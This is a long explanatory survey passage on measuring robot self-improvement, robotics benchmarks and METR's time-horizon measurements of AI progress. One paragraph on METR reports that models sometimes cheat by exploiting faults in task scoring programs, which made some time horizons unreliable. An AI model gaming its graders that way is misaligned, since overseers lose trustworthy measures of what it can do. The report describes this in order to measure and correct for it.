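A robot that improves at several tasks through a fixed training procedure can be at L3 on Zhou's scale but only L1 on Han's. Han's L3 is closest to Zhou's L5, although Zhou's L5 also requires the gain to extend across tasks.

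CoachSI has a fixed training procedure, so it can't get above L1 on Han's scale. The same is true of RoboArchitect as long as the coding model and its instructions stay the same, because each round improves the harness but not the system that designs it. A general promise such as Unitree's, that its humanoids will improve on their own, can't be placed on either scale. That would require knowing what the robots keep after a reset, who corrects them, and whether anything changes the way they learn.

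ENPIRE comes closer to permanently changing the learning procedure. After working on pin insertion, the agents summarized what they had tried and what had worked. New agents received this summary, but none of the old data or policies, before they began work on inserting graphics processors, and they reached a high success rate. If the summary made them better researchers, it improved the learning process itself. Testing this would require a control group of agents with the same task and budget but no summary, and the paper's main text doesn't report one.

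### Comparing the old procedure with the new one

The top level of both scales depends on the fair test described at the start, in which the old and the new learning procedure each improve a copy of the same robot. Both copies then take an independent test. In the notation used earlier, with $B$ for the budget and $J$ for the test score, the benefit of the new procedure is

$$\Delta = J\big(\Phi_{\text{new}}(R, D, B)\big) - J\big(\Phi_{\text{old}}(R, D, B)\big).$$

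Suppose a robot arm moves the cup to the sink in 60 per cent of attempts. One round with the old procedure raises this to 70 per cent, and a second round, with a revised procedure, raises it to 76. The second gain is smaller, at 6 points rather than 10, but the second round had to deal with harder failures. If the revised procedure can also take the original arm from 60 to 76 per cent in a single round, $\Delta$ is 76 minus 70, or 6 points, and the revision is an improvement.

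Han and colleagues propose two forms of the comparison. In one, both procedures receive identical data, which tests how well they use it. In the other, each collects its own data within the same budget, which also tests how well they choose what to practise. Both copies must start with the same policy and memory, while the update code and any notes about how to learn are part of the procedure being tested. This separation is difficult when one component serves both purposes, as a store of past grasps can when it guides the arm and also helps choose its next training examples.

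The test also takes a lot of robot time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 70 and 76 per cent, an evaluator needs about 850 trials of each copy. At FIND's pace of 47 seconds a trial, testing both copies would take about 22 hours, in addition to the time needed to train them. Two training runs of the same procedure can also give different results, so the evaluator would have to repeat the whole comparison several times. The time required probably explains part of the gap in the evidence.

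A third survey, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), reaches the same conclusion as Zhou and colleagues, who found no system that passes. It finds good evidence that robots get better at tasks and that some systems improve their learning procedures, but none of the physical studies it reviews isolates a gain due to recursion.

Luo and colleagues set a stricter standard in one respect, because an agent might find one better training recipe by chance without getting better at finding recipes. They want an experiment with two rounds. What the system learns from its earlier repairs must improve its next revision, and the improved system must then help produce its own next improvement. They also point out that even if this works, a robot's gains may not last, because a grasp that suits one gripper may fail with its replacement, and practice itself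 wears the gripper out.

### A system that claims recursion

Some developers already call their systems "recursive". *RoboEvo²* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed recent claim. Its system alternates between improving the policy and improving the harness, and each is supposed to help the other.

In each round, the policy attempts a set of tasks. For every failure, a coding agent running on GPT-6 Astra looks for a correction with code alone, with code guided by one demonstration, and with code that calls the policy for part of the movement. If more than one correction works, the system keeps the one with the smoothest motion. It also adds useful programs and notes to the harness.

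The system then trains the policy on the successful runs. Where a failure and its correction start from the same situation, the policy also learns to prefer the correction. For example, if a robot arm grasps a cup too low and the agent finds a higher grasp from the same starting point, the policy learns to use the higher grasp and avoid the lower one. Finally, the system tests the new policy and harness against the old ones and keeps those that do better. The next round starts with a stronger policy, which fails in other places and gives the agent better movements to build on.

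In simulation, eight rounds raised the policy's success rate from 11.0 to 84.1 per cent on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that changes the tasks or moves the objects. With the harness helping during the task, the rate rose from 30.4 to 90.5 per cent. The tests used arrangements that hadn't appeared during practice. On a second simulated benchmark, with 50 two-armed tasks, the policy alone went from 46.0 to 77.5 per cent in five rounds. It was trained on 2,500 demonstrations and 5,000 runs that the system had collected itself, and it matched a policy trained on 27,500 demonstrations.

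The coding agent's cost on LIBERO-PRO also fell, from about $431 in the first round to $99 in the last. The policy's failure rate fell roughly as steeply, so the agent may have had fewer failures to work on, and the lower cost doesn't show that it became better at repairs.

The best evidence for recursion comes from an experiment in which Liu and colleagues ran three rounds with the harness frozen and compared the resulting policies with those from the full system.

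| Policy's success rate without the harness | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness frozen | 11.0% | 22.3% | 28.5% | 33.6% |
| Policy and harness both improve | 11.0% | 32.1% | 42.8% | 52.3% |

The full system's lead grows from 9.8 to 18.7 points. The team interprets this as a sign that the improving harness trains the policy increasingly well. That may well be true, but the comparison can't rule out a simpler explanation: the full system has the better policy after the first round, and a better policy produces more successful runs to learn from. By the third round, the two versions differ in their policies, data and harnesses. They share a starting point only in the first round, when the full system had the added benefit of the agent's repairs to the harness.

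The test at the end of each round compares the new robot with the old one under matched conditions, but a test for recursion has to compare the new way of learning with the old way. The gains in the table also shrink each round, from 21.1 to 10.7 to 9.5 points for the full system. The remaining failures are probably harder to fix, so the smaller gains are evidence neither for nor against recursion.

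RoboEvo²'s level on the two scales depends on the role of its harness. Zhou and colleagues count the harness as part of the robot that does the tasks. The system doesn't change the steps of each round, the training method or the rule for accepting changes, which suggests L3 on their scale. On Han's scale, the harness is also part of the learning process because it helps find the corrections that train the policy, so there is a good case for placing RoboEvo² at L2. The main results don't show it reaching the top of either scale.

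The tests on a physical robot are further from recursion because the team transferred the harness from simulation to a Unitree G1-D and kept it fixed. The system collected 120 successful runs of four tasks without anyone steering the robot, although an operator had to reposition the robot and objects after failures. The resulting policy succeeded in 34 of 40 trials, compared with 32 of 40 for a policy trained on 200 human demonstrations. When the new policy was used with the harness, the robot succeeded in 38. The robot therefore learned these tasks without human demonstrations and with no visible loss in performance, which is useful whether or not the system is recursive.

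A direct test would train the original policy for one round with each of two harnesses, the original one and the one from a late round. Both runs would get the same stored data, number of attempts and budget for the coding agent. If the late harness repeatedly produced the better policy on several new tasks, the system would have improved its own way of learning. Running this test in a simulator would be much easier than running 22 hours of trials with a real arm.

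## How fast are robots getting better?

RoboEvo² raised a policy's success rate on a simulated benchmark from 11 to 84 per cent, but this result covers only one method and one set of tasks. Measuring how fast robots in general are improving requires giving the same test to the best systems of different years. Few robot tests have stayed both unchanged and difficult for long enough for such comparisons, so the available data series are short, and each covers only part of what people mean by a better robot.

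### A benchmark that models could memorise

LIBERO is the simulated benchmark that VLA developers use most. In it, a robot arm does short chores, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that most VLAs already succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. At that level a benchmark is nearly saturated, because even a far better model can gain only a few points.

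The team also argues that the high scores never meant much. LIBERO's test tasks have the same instructions, objects and backgrounds as its training tasks, and the objects start in almost the same places. A model can therefore do well by repeating movements it has memorised. When the researchers replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they took the bottle away, it closed its gripper where the bottle had been. It also carried out the usual task when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters.

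LIBERO-PRO is a benchmark for such changes. It varies the look of the objects, their positions, the wording of the instructions, the task and the surroundings. The success rates of three well-known VLAs, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, fell to zero or close to it when objects were moved or the task changed slightly. The main exception was π0.5, which still succeeded 38 per cent of the time on one group of tasks with moved objects. The results for reworded instructions are less clear, because the paper's introduction describes the models as severely sensitive to rewording, while its results section describes them as apparently stable and attributes this to overfitting.

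A score of zero shows that the models had not learned to look for the object, but it doesn't show that this is hard to learn. Within about a year, other systems were doing well on the same benchmark. RoboEvo²'s policy scored its 84 per cent there. A system called RAX (Robot Agent eXploration) scored 84.4 per cent with moved objects, compared with 42.3 per cent for a recent policy called VPP2, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *机器人的o1时刻来了！哈佛、伯克利、英伟达推出探索Scaling Law，五大基准平均领先37.4个点* (2026). On the original LIBERO, RAX scored 98.5 per cent.

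This is one of the steepest rises in robotics, but the early and late scores come from different kinds of test. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 were tested on the changed scenes without preparation, whereas RoboEvo² practised on the benchmark's tasks for eight rounds and RAX had up to five practice episodes to adapt. The rise is good evidence that developers can quickly fix a weakness once a benchmark has revealed it and the robot can practise in the simulator, but weaker evidence that a new robot will find a moved cup at the first attempt.

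Harder simulated benchmarks leave more room for improvement. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 policies on 42 simulated tasks that require precision, memory, long sequences of steps or understanding unfamiliar instructions. In July 2026, the best policy had an average success rate of 8.8 per cent. Experienced operators steering the same simulated arms achieved 76 per cent, so most of the best policy's shortfall from 100 per cent comes from the policy rather than from impossible tasks.

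Some RoboDojo tasks also come in a version with random backgrounds, random lighting and up to 25 stray objects. The leading policy's score on these tasks, which includes partial credit, fell from 22.0 out of 100 in the standard version to 1.6 in the randomized one. Spatial Forcing, which had the smallest drop among the top few policies, fell from 21.3 to 7.0.

By October 2026, RAX had reached 78.3 per cent on a subset of difficult RoboDojo tasks, where the best earlier system had scored 24.9 per cent. This result is not directly comparable with the 8.8 per cent from three months earlier, which is an average over the whole benchmark. RAX also explores each task before the test, which the policies in the July ranking did not do.

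The same article reports a rise from 8.2 to 46.5 per cent on difficult tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of simulated household activities. Comparisons over time on this benchmark have to distinguish full success from partial credit. BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* for 2025 ranks policies by the Q-score, which is roughly the share of a task's sub-goals that the robot achieves. If a robot has to put ten dishes away and always leaves one on the table, its Q-score is 0.9 and its success rate is zero. A higher Q-score is still progress, but a household may not notice it until the success rate rises too.

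### Shared tests on real robots

Tests on physical robots avoid the sim-to-real gap but are much harder to repeat. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) spreads the testing over seven academic institutions that all use the same type of robot arm. Evaluators choose their own task and scene, run two policies one after the other without knowing which is which, and record which did better. More than 600 of these comparisons, covering seven policies, produced a more accurate ranking than a conventional test at a single site.

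A ranking like this shows which policies are ahead, but it can't by itself show how fast the field is improving. If every policy became twice as reliable, the order could stay the same.

*RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) instead reports success rates, using ten robots of four types that outside developers can control over the internet. Its first benchmark, Table30, has 30 tasks on or around a table, and developers can train on up to 1,000 demonstrations of each. At the launch in October 2025, the best entry was a version of π0.5 trained by the organisers, with a success rate of 42.7 per cent. Its predecessor, π0, reached 28.3 per cent. By about spring 2026, the top score had risen to roughly 60 per cent.

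If these figures are comparable, the failure rate fell from about 57 to 40 per cent in roughly half a year. That is clear progress, though the robot still fails often. The organisers also cannot check which model a developer runs, because the model stays on the developer's own computer. In theory, a person could be steering the robot instead.

Yakefu and colleagues found that results can depend heavily on who lays out the objects. They compared testers who had recorded the demonstrations, testers who had only read the instruction, and the developers of the models. The developers got the best results. After watching a few runs, they placed the objects where the robot was more likely to succeed, which the team calls a "sweet spot". Testers who had only read the instruction got the least stable results, because they sometimes hit the sweet spot by accident and sometimes missed it.

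RoboChallenge now overlays a reference photograph on the tester's live camera picture, and the tester moves the objects until the two match. This makes scores easier to reproduce. But fixed starting positions also make it possible for developers to tune their models to them, although the organisers say they have not seen this happen.

RoboDojo uses a similar overlay for its physical tests, which cover 18 tasks on three two-armed robots. π0.5 came first there too, but it succeeded in only 23 of 180 trials (12.8 per cent). Human operators controlling the same robots succeeded every time. On one of the robots, π0.5 stacked bowls in six of ten trials and stood bottles upright in five, but it never inserted a charger.

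### What happens outside the laboratory

The largest of these tests, *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compared five VLAs and three general-purpose AI models on four kinds of robot. It ran from 17 September to 28 October 2026 at 124 sites in homes, offices, food courts, parks and factories. In the open part, paid evaluators thought up tasks using whatever was available and ran two systems on each, making 5,699 comparisons. The systems had no training for these tasks.

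No system succeeded in more than 13 per cent of attempts in any of the six task categories. The systems succeeded in 30.7 per cent of attempts on tasks that evaluators rated from 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, but in only 0.4 per cent on tasks rated 9 or 10. On the hardest tasks they completed an average of 3.5 per cent of the intermediate steps, so they usually failed near the beginning.

The general-purpose models were competitive with the specialised robot policies (VLAs). Of 901 direct comparisons, the general-purpose model got further in 394, the VLA in 265, and the rest were ties. Results varied widely by model, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra ahead of the VLAs by 11 to 12 points of progress and Grok 4.7 behind by 7.5.

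Results were far better when the team first gave each VLA 100 demonstrations of a task, recorded with the same robot in the same place. The best policy then succeeded in 82.4 per cent of trials on a cheap single arm called the SO-101, 84 per cent on a Franka research arm and 93.6 per cent on a two-armed robot. Each figure is an average over five tasks. The open test used different tasks, so the difference in results doesn't show precisely how much the demonstrations helped. On the Unitree G1 humanoid, no policy completed any of the five tasks, even after training.

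A policy's rank also depended heavily on the robot. Nguyen and colleagues found that agreement between rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was only 0.24 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Even on a single robot, results varied by task. One policy opened a drawer in all 25 trials but never put a marker in its holder, while another never opened the drawer but succeeded with the marker 88 per cent of the time.

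Open tests have a further problem for anyone who wants a trend, because evaluators may think up harder tasks as robots improve. The success rate could then stay flat for years while the robots got better. Nguyen and colleagues deal with this by estimating the ability of each policy and the difficulty of each task together. If $\theta_p$ is the ability of policy $p$ and $\beta_t$ the difficulty of task $t$, the chance of success is

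$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_p-\beta_t)}}.$$

When a policy's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50 per cent. The published ratings are scaled so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. For example, if one policy succeeds at a task once in 11 attempts, a policy rated 400 points higher should succeed about half the time.

If the organisers keep some of today's policies in the pool, they can rate the policies of 2027 and 2028 on the same scale even though the tasks will have changed. This may become the best measure of how fast robots are improving, though it covers only six weeks so far.

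### One model, eight scores

π0.5 appears in most of these tests, so it shows how much a result depends on the test.

| Test | Conditions | Success rate of π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | Simulated chores almost identical to the training tasks | Above 90% |
| LIBERO-PRO | One group of these chores with the objects moved | 38% |
| RoboDojo, simulation | 42 varied tasks | 6.9% |
| RoboDojo, real robots | 18 tasks on three robots | 12.8% |
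| RoboChallenge | 30 table tasks, version trained by the organisers | 42.7% |
| RoboChallenge | The same tasks, generalist version trained by student volunteers | 17.7% |
| RoboColosseum, Franka arm | Five tasks, 100 demonstrations of each | 84.0% |
| RoboColosseum, two-armed robot | Five tasks, 100 demonstrations of each | 93.6% |

All eight figures could accurately describe the same family of models, so a score can appear to rise from 7 to 94 per cent only because the test changed. The two RoboChallenge rows show that how a team trains the model can more than double its score on identical tasks.

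Comparing successive models from one company can mislead in the same way. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 succeeded in 3.9 per cent of trials in RoboDojo's physical tests. Its successor, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, succeeded 86.2 per cent of the time when Tao and colleagues tested it on single skills in a simulated kitchen. The newer model may well be much better, but we can't tell by how much from such different tests. Single skills are also easier than long tasks. Another policy in the same simulator succeeded 79.2 per cent of the time on single skills and 47.4 per cent on long tasks.

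The rules on retries vary as well. ENPIRE allowed the robot eight retries in reaching its 99 per cent success rate, while other teams count the first slip as a failure. Companies also choose which attempts to publish in their videos, which introduces a selection effect. For these reasons, there is no accepted curve for "robot ability" to extend into the future. Each series measures progress on its own tasks, as long as the robots, scenes, training data and rules stay the same.

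### Does more data reliably make a better robot?

Researchers could also measure how performance grows with the amount of training, and then ask how fast the training is growing. A *scaling law* is a formula for this relationship. The usual form is

$$E(N) = a N^{-b},$$

where $E$ is the failure rate, $N$ the amount of data or practice, and $a$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to experiments. The larger $b$ is, the more each extra hour helps.

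The results for SOP, the system behind AgiBot's fleet learning, can illustrate the calculation. Its failure rate was 19.5 per cent after 3 robot-hours of practice and 7.5 per cent after 12. The curve through these points is

$$E(N) \approx 0.42\,N^{-0.69}.$$

On this curve, halving the failure rate takes about 2.7 times as much practice. A success rate of 99 per cent would take about 220 robot-hours, and 99.9 per cent about 6,300. Each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes 28 times as much practice.

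This is only an illustration, since some curve of this form fits almost any two points. A third measurement, for instance at 50 robot-hours, would test the curve. The calculation also leaves out all the data used to train the starting policy. It assumes that the extra hours contain new situations, but a thousand more hours with the same cup on the same counter may add very little.

Several companies are betting that larger datasets will bring steady improvement. According to *Where Autonomy Works*, a report by Rivière and Denain (2026) for the research organisation Epoch AI, Generalist AI trains on large collections of real robot data and Skild AI on massive simulations, while 1X derives its robot's movements from a pretrained model that generates video. The report finds early signs that broad training helps. In a Toyota Research Institute study with 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials,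 a broadly trained model matched or beat specialist models on nearly all tasks once it had been adapted to them. This result supports the general direction of the companies' bet, but it doesn't give a value for the exponent $b$.

The RAX paper claims a scaling law for practice instead of data. In RAX, a coding agent develops a control program for each task through practice, while the weights of all the neural networks stay fixed. In the simulated task of inserting a charger, the success rate rose from 26 per cent after four practice episodes to 94 per cent after eight. For swapping blocks, it rose from 34 per cent after four to 100 per cent after sixteen.

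For the charger, the formula gives a $b$ of about 3.6, five times as large as for SOP. This is probably because SOP makes many small changes to a policy that already mostly works, whereas a coding agent may suddenly find a method that works nearly every time. If so, the charger result depends more on how long the search took than on a smooth law, and the search could take much longer for another task.

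RAX also worked on physical robots. According to 机器之心, it learned tasks such as inserting a peg with 0.1 millimetres of clearance from less than two hours of its own practice, without human demonstrations. In a task with an air fryer, the AI model needed about 72 minutes of computing during the first successful attempt, while the finished program that stored the solution needed 18 seconds. The article gives no success rates for the physical tasks, so it is unclear how reliable the method is on them.

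### From success rates to working hours

Percentages are a poor guide to how useful a robot is. If a task takes $\tau$ minutes and succeeds with probability $p$, the average working time between failures is

$$T = \frac{\tau}{1-p}.$$

For a robot that does one task every three minutes, this gives:

| Success rate | Average time between failures | Failures in an eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 minutes | 16 |
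| 95% | 1 hour | 8 |
| 99% | 5 hours | 1.6 |
| 99.9% | 50 hours | 0.16 |

When a robot's success rate rises from 90 to 99 per cent, the average time between failures grows tenfold. A rise from 50 to 59 per cent, also nine points, lengthens that time by only about a fifth. A benchmark curve that flattens near the top can therefore hide the improvement that makes a robot worth buying.

The consequences of a failure matter too. A robot can try again with a badly folded towel, but if it drops a glass, the owner may have to sweep the floor before the robot can go on.

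Rivière and Denain collected evidence on working robots up to February 2026. Most of the reliability figures come from the companies themselves.

| Robot and job | Reliability | Speed compared with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Dyna Robotics, folding napkins for 24 hours | 99.4% | About 60% |
| Figure, sorting packages for one hour | About 95% | About a quarter |
| Physical Intelligence, folding T-shirts and shorts | 95% | Much slower; about a fifth for simple items |
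| Amazon's Vulcan, picking and stowing warehouse items | Probably above 99% | Close to human |

Dyna's robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, about one every 100 seconds. A failure rate of 0.6 per cent means about five bad folds, or roughly one every five hours. Yet the company reports no human interventions, because the robot could carry on with the next napkin after a bad fold. Time between failures and time between interventions are therefore different measures, and a buyer would want to know both.

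A slow robot can still do a full day's work because it can run for longer than a person. At 60 per cent of human speed, a robot folds as much in 24 hours as a person does in just over 14. At 40 per cent, it needs 20 hours to match an eight-hour shift. Rivière and Denain therefore don't consider speed the main obstacle, even though robots in their survey typically take three to ten times as long as people.

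They think the main obstacle is *transfer*, the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks. Dyna's robots also folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months, and 99 per cent passed the quality check. This is much stronger evidence than a video, but towels are all rather alike. Physical Intelligence's success rate fell from 95 per cent on T-shirts and shorts to 75 per cent on harder items such as jeans. In another demonstration, its robot lined up a key with a lock without looking at the keyhole and then turned it, which suggests it had trained on exactly that lock.

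The report sorts each task into one of five stages, from early research to normal commercial use. Of the five industrial tasks, only picking and placing varied items had reached commercial use. None of the six household tasks had got beyond the laboratory stage, although folding laundry and tidying a bedroom came closest. Repeating the survey every year with the same definitions would show how quickly robots move from demonstrations to paid work, but a single survey shows only where they stood in February 2026.

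### A doubling time for machines that move

Self-driving cars provide a longer record from the physical world. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, included them in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The paper uses Tesla drivers' reports of how far the car's software drives before they have to intervene. METR converts these distances into driving time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on motorways.

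To get a time horizon, METR treats the chance of an intervention as equal in every minute. If the average time between interventions is $T$, the chance of driving for a time $t$ without one is $e^{-t/T}$. This equals one half when

$$t = T\ln 2 \approx 0.69\,T.$$

A robot that fails every 30 minutes on average would have a 50 per cent time horizon of about 21 minutes by this method.

Tesla's time horizon doubled about every 20 months, whereas METR found doubling times of two to six months for software, mathematics and science questions. Doubling every 20 months means growing by about 50 per cent a year, while doubling every four months means growing eightfold in a year. Going from 30 minutes between failures to eight hours requires four doublings, which would take nearly seven years at Tesla's pace and 16 months at a four-month pace.

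The 20-month figure is rough, because drivers may switch the software on only where they expect it to work, and they choose when to intervene. Tesla may also not represent the best of the field. METR thinks Tesla's competitor Waymo is probably far ahead, but Waymo doesn't publish the necessary data.

It is also unclear whether a trend for cars applies to robot arms. Rivière and Denain point out that getting around requires less precision than handling objects. A robot can cross a room ten centimetres off course without any harm, but it has to be more accurate when it reaches for a glass. But a mistake on the road can kill somebody, so a car has to be far more reliable than a towel-folding robot before it can work without supervision.

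METR's comparison also includes RLBench, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. METR used the length of the recorded demonstrations in 18 tasks as the human time and combined it with scores from a public leaderboard. This method assumes that longer tasks are harder, which METR had not yet confirmed for RLBench. METR said it still wanted task-by-task results to test this assumption.

For physical work, the time a task takes a person may be only weakly related to how hard it is for a robot. A person can insert a charger in a few seconds, but π0.5 failed at it in all ten attempts. Carrying a box through a warehouse takes minutes, and robots already do it commercially. METR found a similar problem with questions about videos. The length of a video was only weakly related to the difficulty of the questions, so METR left those benchmarks out of its main comparison.

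METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a tracker still updated in 2026, repeats the finding that other fields show similar exponential trends at different levels. But the tasks behind its main series are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. There doesn't yet seem to be an accepted doubling time for robots that handle real objects.

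## How fast is AI improving outside robotics?

Testing an AI system on a computer takes much less work than testing a robot. Nobody has to reset objects after each attempt, a program can check most of the results, and researchers can run the same test on next year's model. There are several doubling times for AI systems that write software, but still no accepted one for robots that handle objects.

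"AI is advancing rapidly" can mean that AI systems are much better than they used to be, that they are improving at a fast but steady rate, or that the rate itself is increasing. Two measurements are enough to show that systems have improved, but researchers need enough measurements to estimate the rate in two separate periods to show that it has increased.

The answer also depends on the unit. Suppose a system can do 10-minute tasks one year, then 20-, 40- and 80-minute tasks over the next three years. The yearly gain in minutes keeps growing, but the doubling time stays at twelve months. For time horizons, an increasing rate means that the doubling time gets shorter.

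### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's January 2026 test suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software. For most of its tasks, METR hired skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and timed them. They worked as fast as they could, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI system. METR leaves out failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times:

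$$t = (t_1 t_2 \cdots t_n)^{1/n}.$$

If three people take one, two and four hours to finish a task, it counts as a two-hour task. The ordinary average would be 2 hours 20 minutes, because it gives more weight to the slowest person.

A long task has to be one connected piece of work, such as repairing a complex program in which each fix reveals another fault. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, since a thousand people could solve them at the same time.

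The AI system attempts each task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls from nearly 100 per cent success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. If $h$ is the 50 per cent time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply the curve falls, the predicted chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

The 80 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 0.8. For example, if $h$ is four hours and $\beta$ is 1, the system should succeed at half of the four-hour tasks, 80 per cent of the one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of the 16-hour tasks. It would succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about two and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent time horizon, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

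A model with a 50 per cent success rate may succeed at some tasks every time and fail at others every time. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From minutes to hours in three years

The first five rows of this table come from measurements that METR (2026) published in January. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May.

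| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
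| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |

In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the values of recent models by up to 20 per cent. This hardly affects the large improvement on these tasks, since the last value in the series is more than 250 times the first.

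The rate is less certain because it depends on where the series starts. A time horizon that doubles every $d$ days grows by a factor of $2^{365/d}$ in a year. METR's January data give three quite different rates.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The three doubling times get shorter in the later periods, which is evidence that the time horizon's growth rate has increased since 2019. But the later periods contain fewer models, so one unusually good or bad result can shift the doubling time considerably.

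METR's change of tasks also accounts for some of the apparent speed. With its previous set of 170 tasks, the doubling time was 165 days measured from 2023 and 109 days measured from 2024. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

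Making a task ten times longer also doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming a fixed relationship between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the growth in their time horizons probably exaggerates how much they improved in those two years. Later models were already past that range, and their time horizons still grew quickly.

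### Five timed tasks out of 31

Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. With so few long tasks, two or three lucky successes can shift the whole curve, which helps explain why the range for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide, from five to 66 hours. METR had people's actual times for five of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the other 26.

METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The result for Claude Mythos Preview is at that limit, so this series can't show whether growth in time horizons slowed or sped up after the spring of 2026.

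Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. The forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that every time horizon could be 2.3 times too long or too short if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's. Including the failed human attempts would raise the time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

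The doubling time is more robust for a simple reason. If METR's human times are all a factor $c$ too long, every model's time horizon is too long by the same factor, and

$$\log(c\,h) = \log c + \log h.$$

If METR underestimated the length of every task by the same factor, correcting the error would move the line up on a logarithmic chart without making it steeper. The line would get steeper if the error were larger for long tasks than for short ones. ErnestScribbler could not rule out, for example, that METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than METR's figures suggest.

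Models can also cheat by exploiting a fault in the program that scores a task instead of doing the task. METR searches the attempts for signs of this and has several people check the suspicious ones, but it still has to decide how to count the cheats. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 40 are honest successes, 20 are cheats and 40 are failures. Its success rate is 40 per cent if the cheats count as failures, 60 per cent if they count as successes and 50 per cent if METR leaves them out. On long tasks, such a difference can change the time horizon by many hours. In June 2026, METR arrived at three very different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust.

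### Benchmark hours and office minutes

A system that fails half the time is often of little use, as the earlier calculations for robots showed. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to METR's headline figure for this reason and points out that nobody has comparable data for success rates of 95 or 99 per cent. At 80 per cent, the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview is about four hours, a quarter or less of its 50 per cent value. METR found that the 50 and 80 per cent time horizons have grown at a similar rate, so the stricter standard affects the length of the time horizon much more than its growth rate.

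METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Each has complete instructions and a definite test of success, and the system doesn't have to deal with colleagues or recover from serious mistakes. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. The systems succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for unclear tasks and faulty tools. He estimates that the benchmark trend would predict tasks 33 times as long at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

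Much of this gap may come from how the tasks are timed. METR's times are for somebody new to the project, and Naam notes that an expert may be up to ten times as fast. A task that takes a newcomer four hours could then take an expert 24 minutes, which isn't far from 16. But the companies were using newer models than Claude Mythos Preview, and these should have done better, so familiarity probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict. This is only one company over a few months, but it is a reason not to assume that the trend on tidy tasks holds for ordinary work.

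METR has since started to test messier work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, updates METR's measurements. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

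This pattern fits the way developers train these models. In reinforcement learning, a program can score an attempt in a fraction of a second when the task is to fix a bug or solve an equation, but it may take months to find out whether a new research direction works.

### One index from many benchmarks

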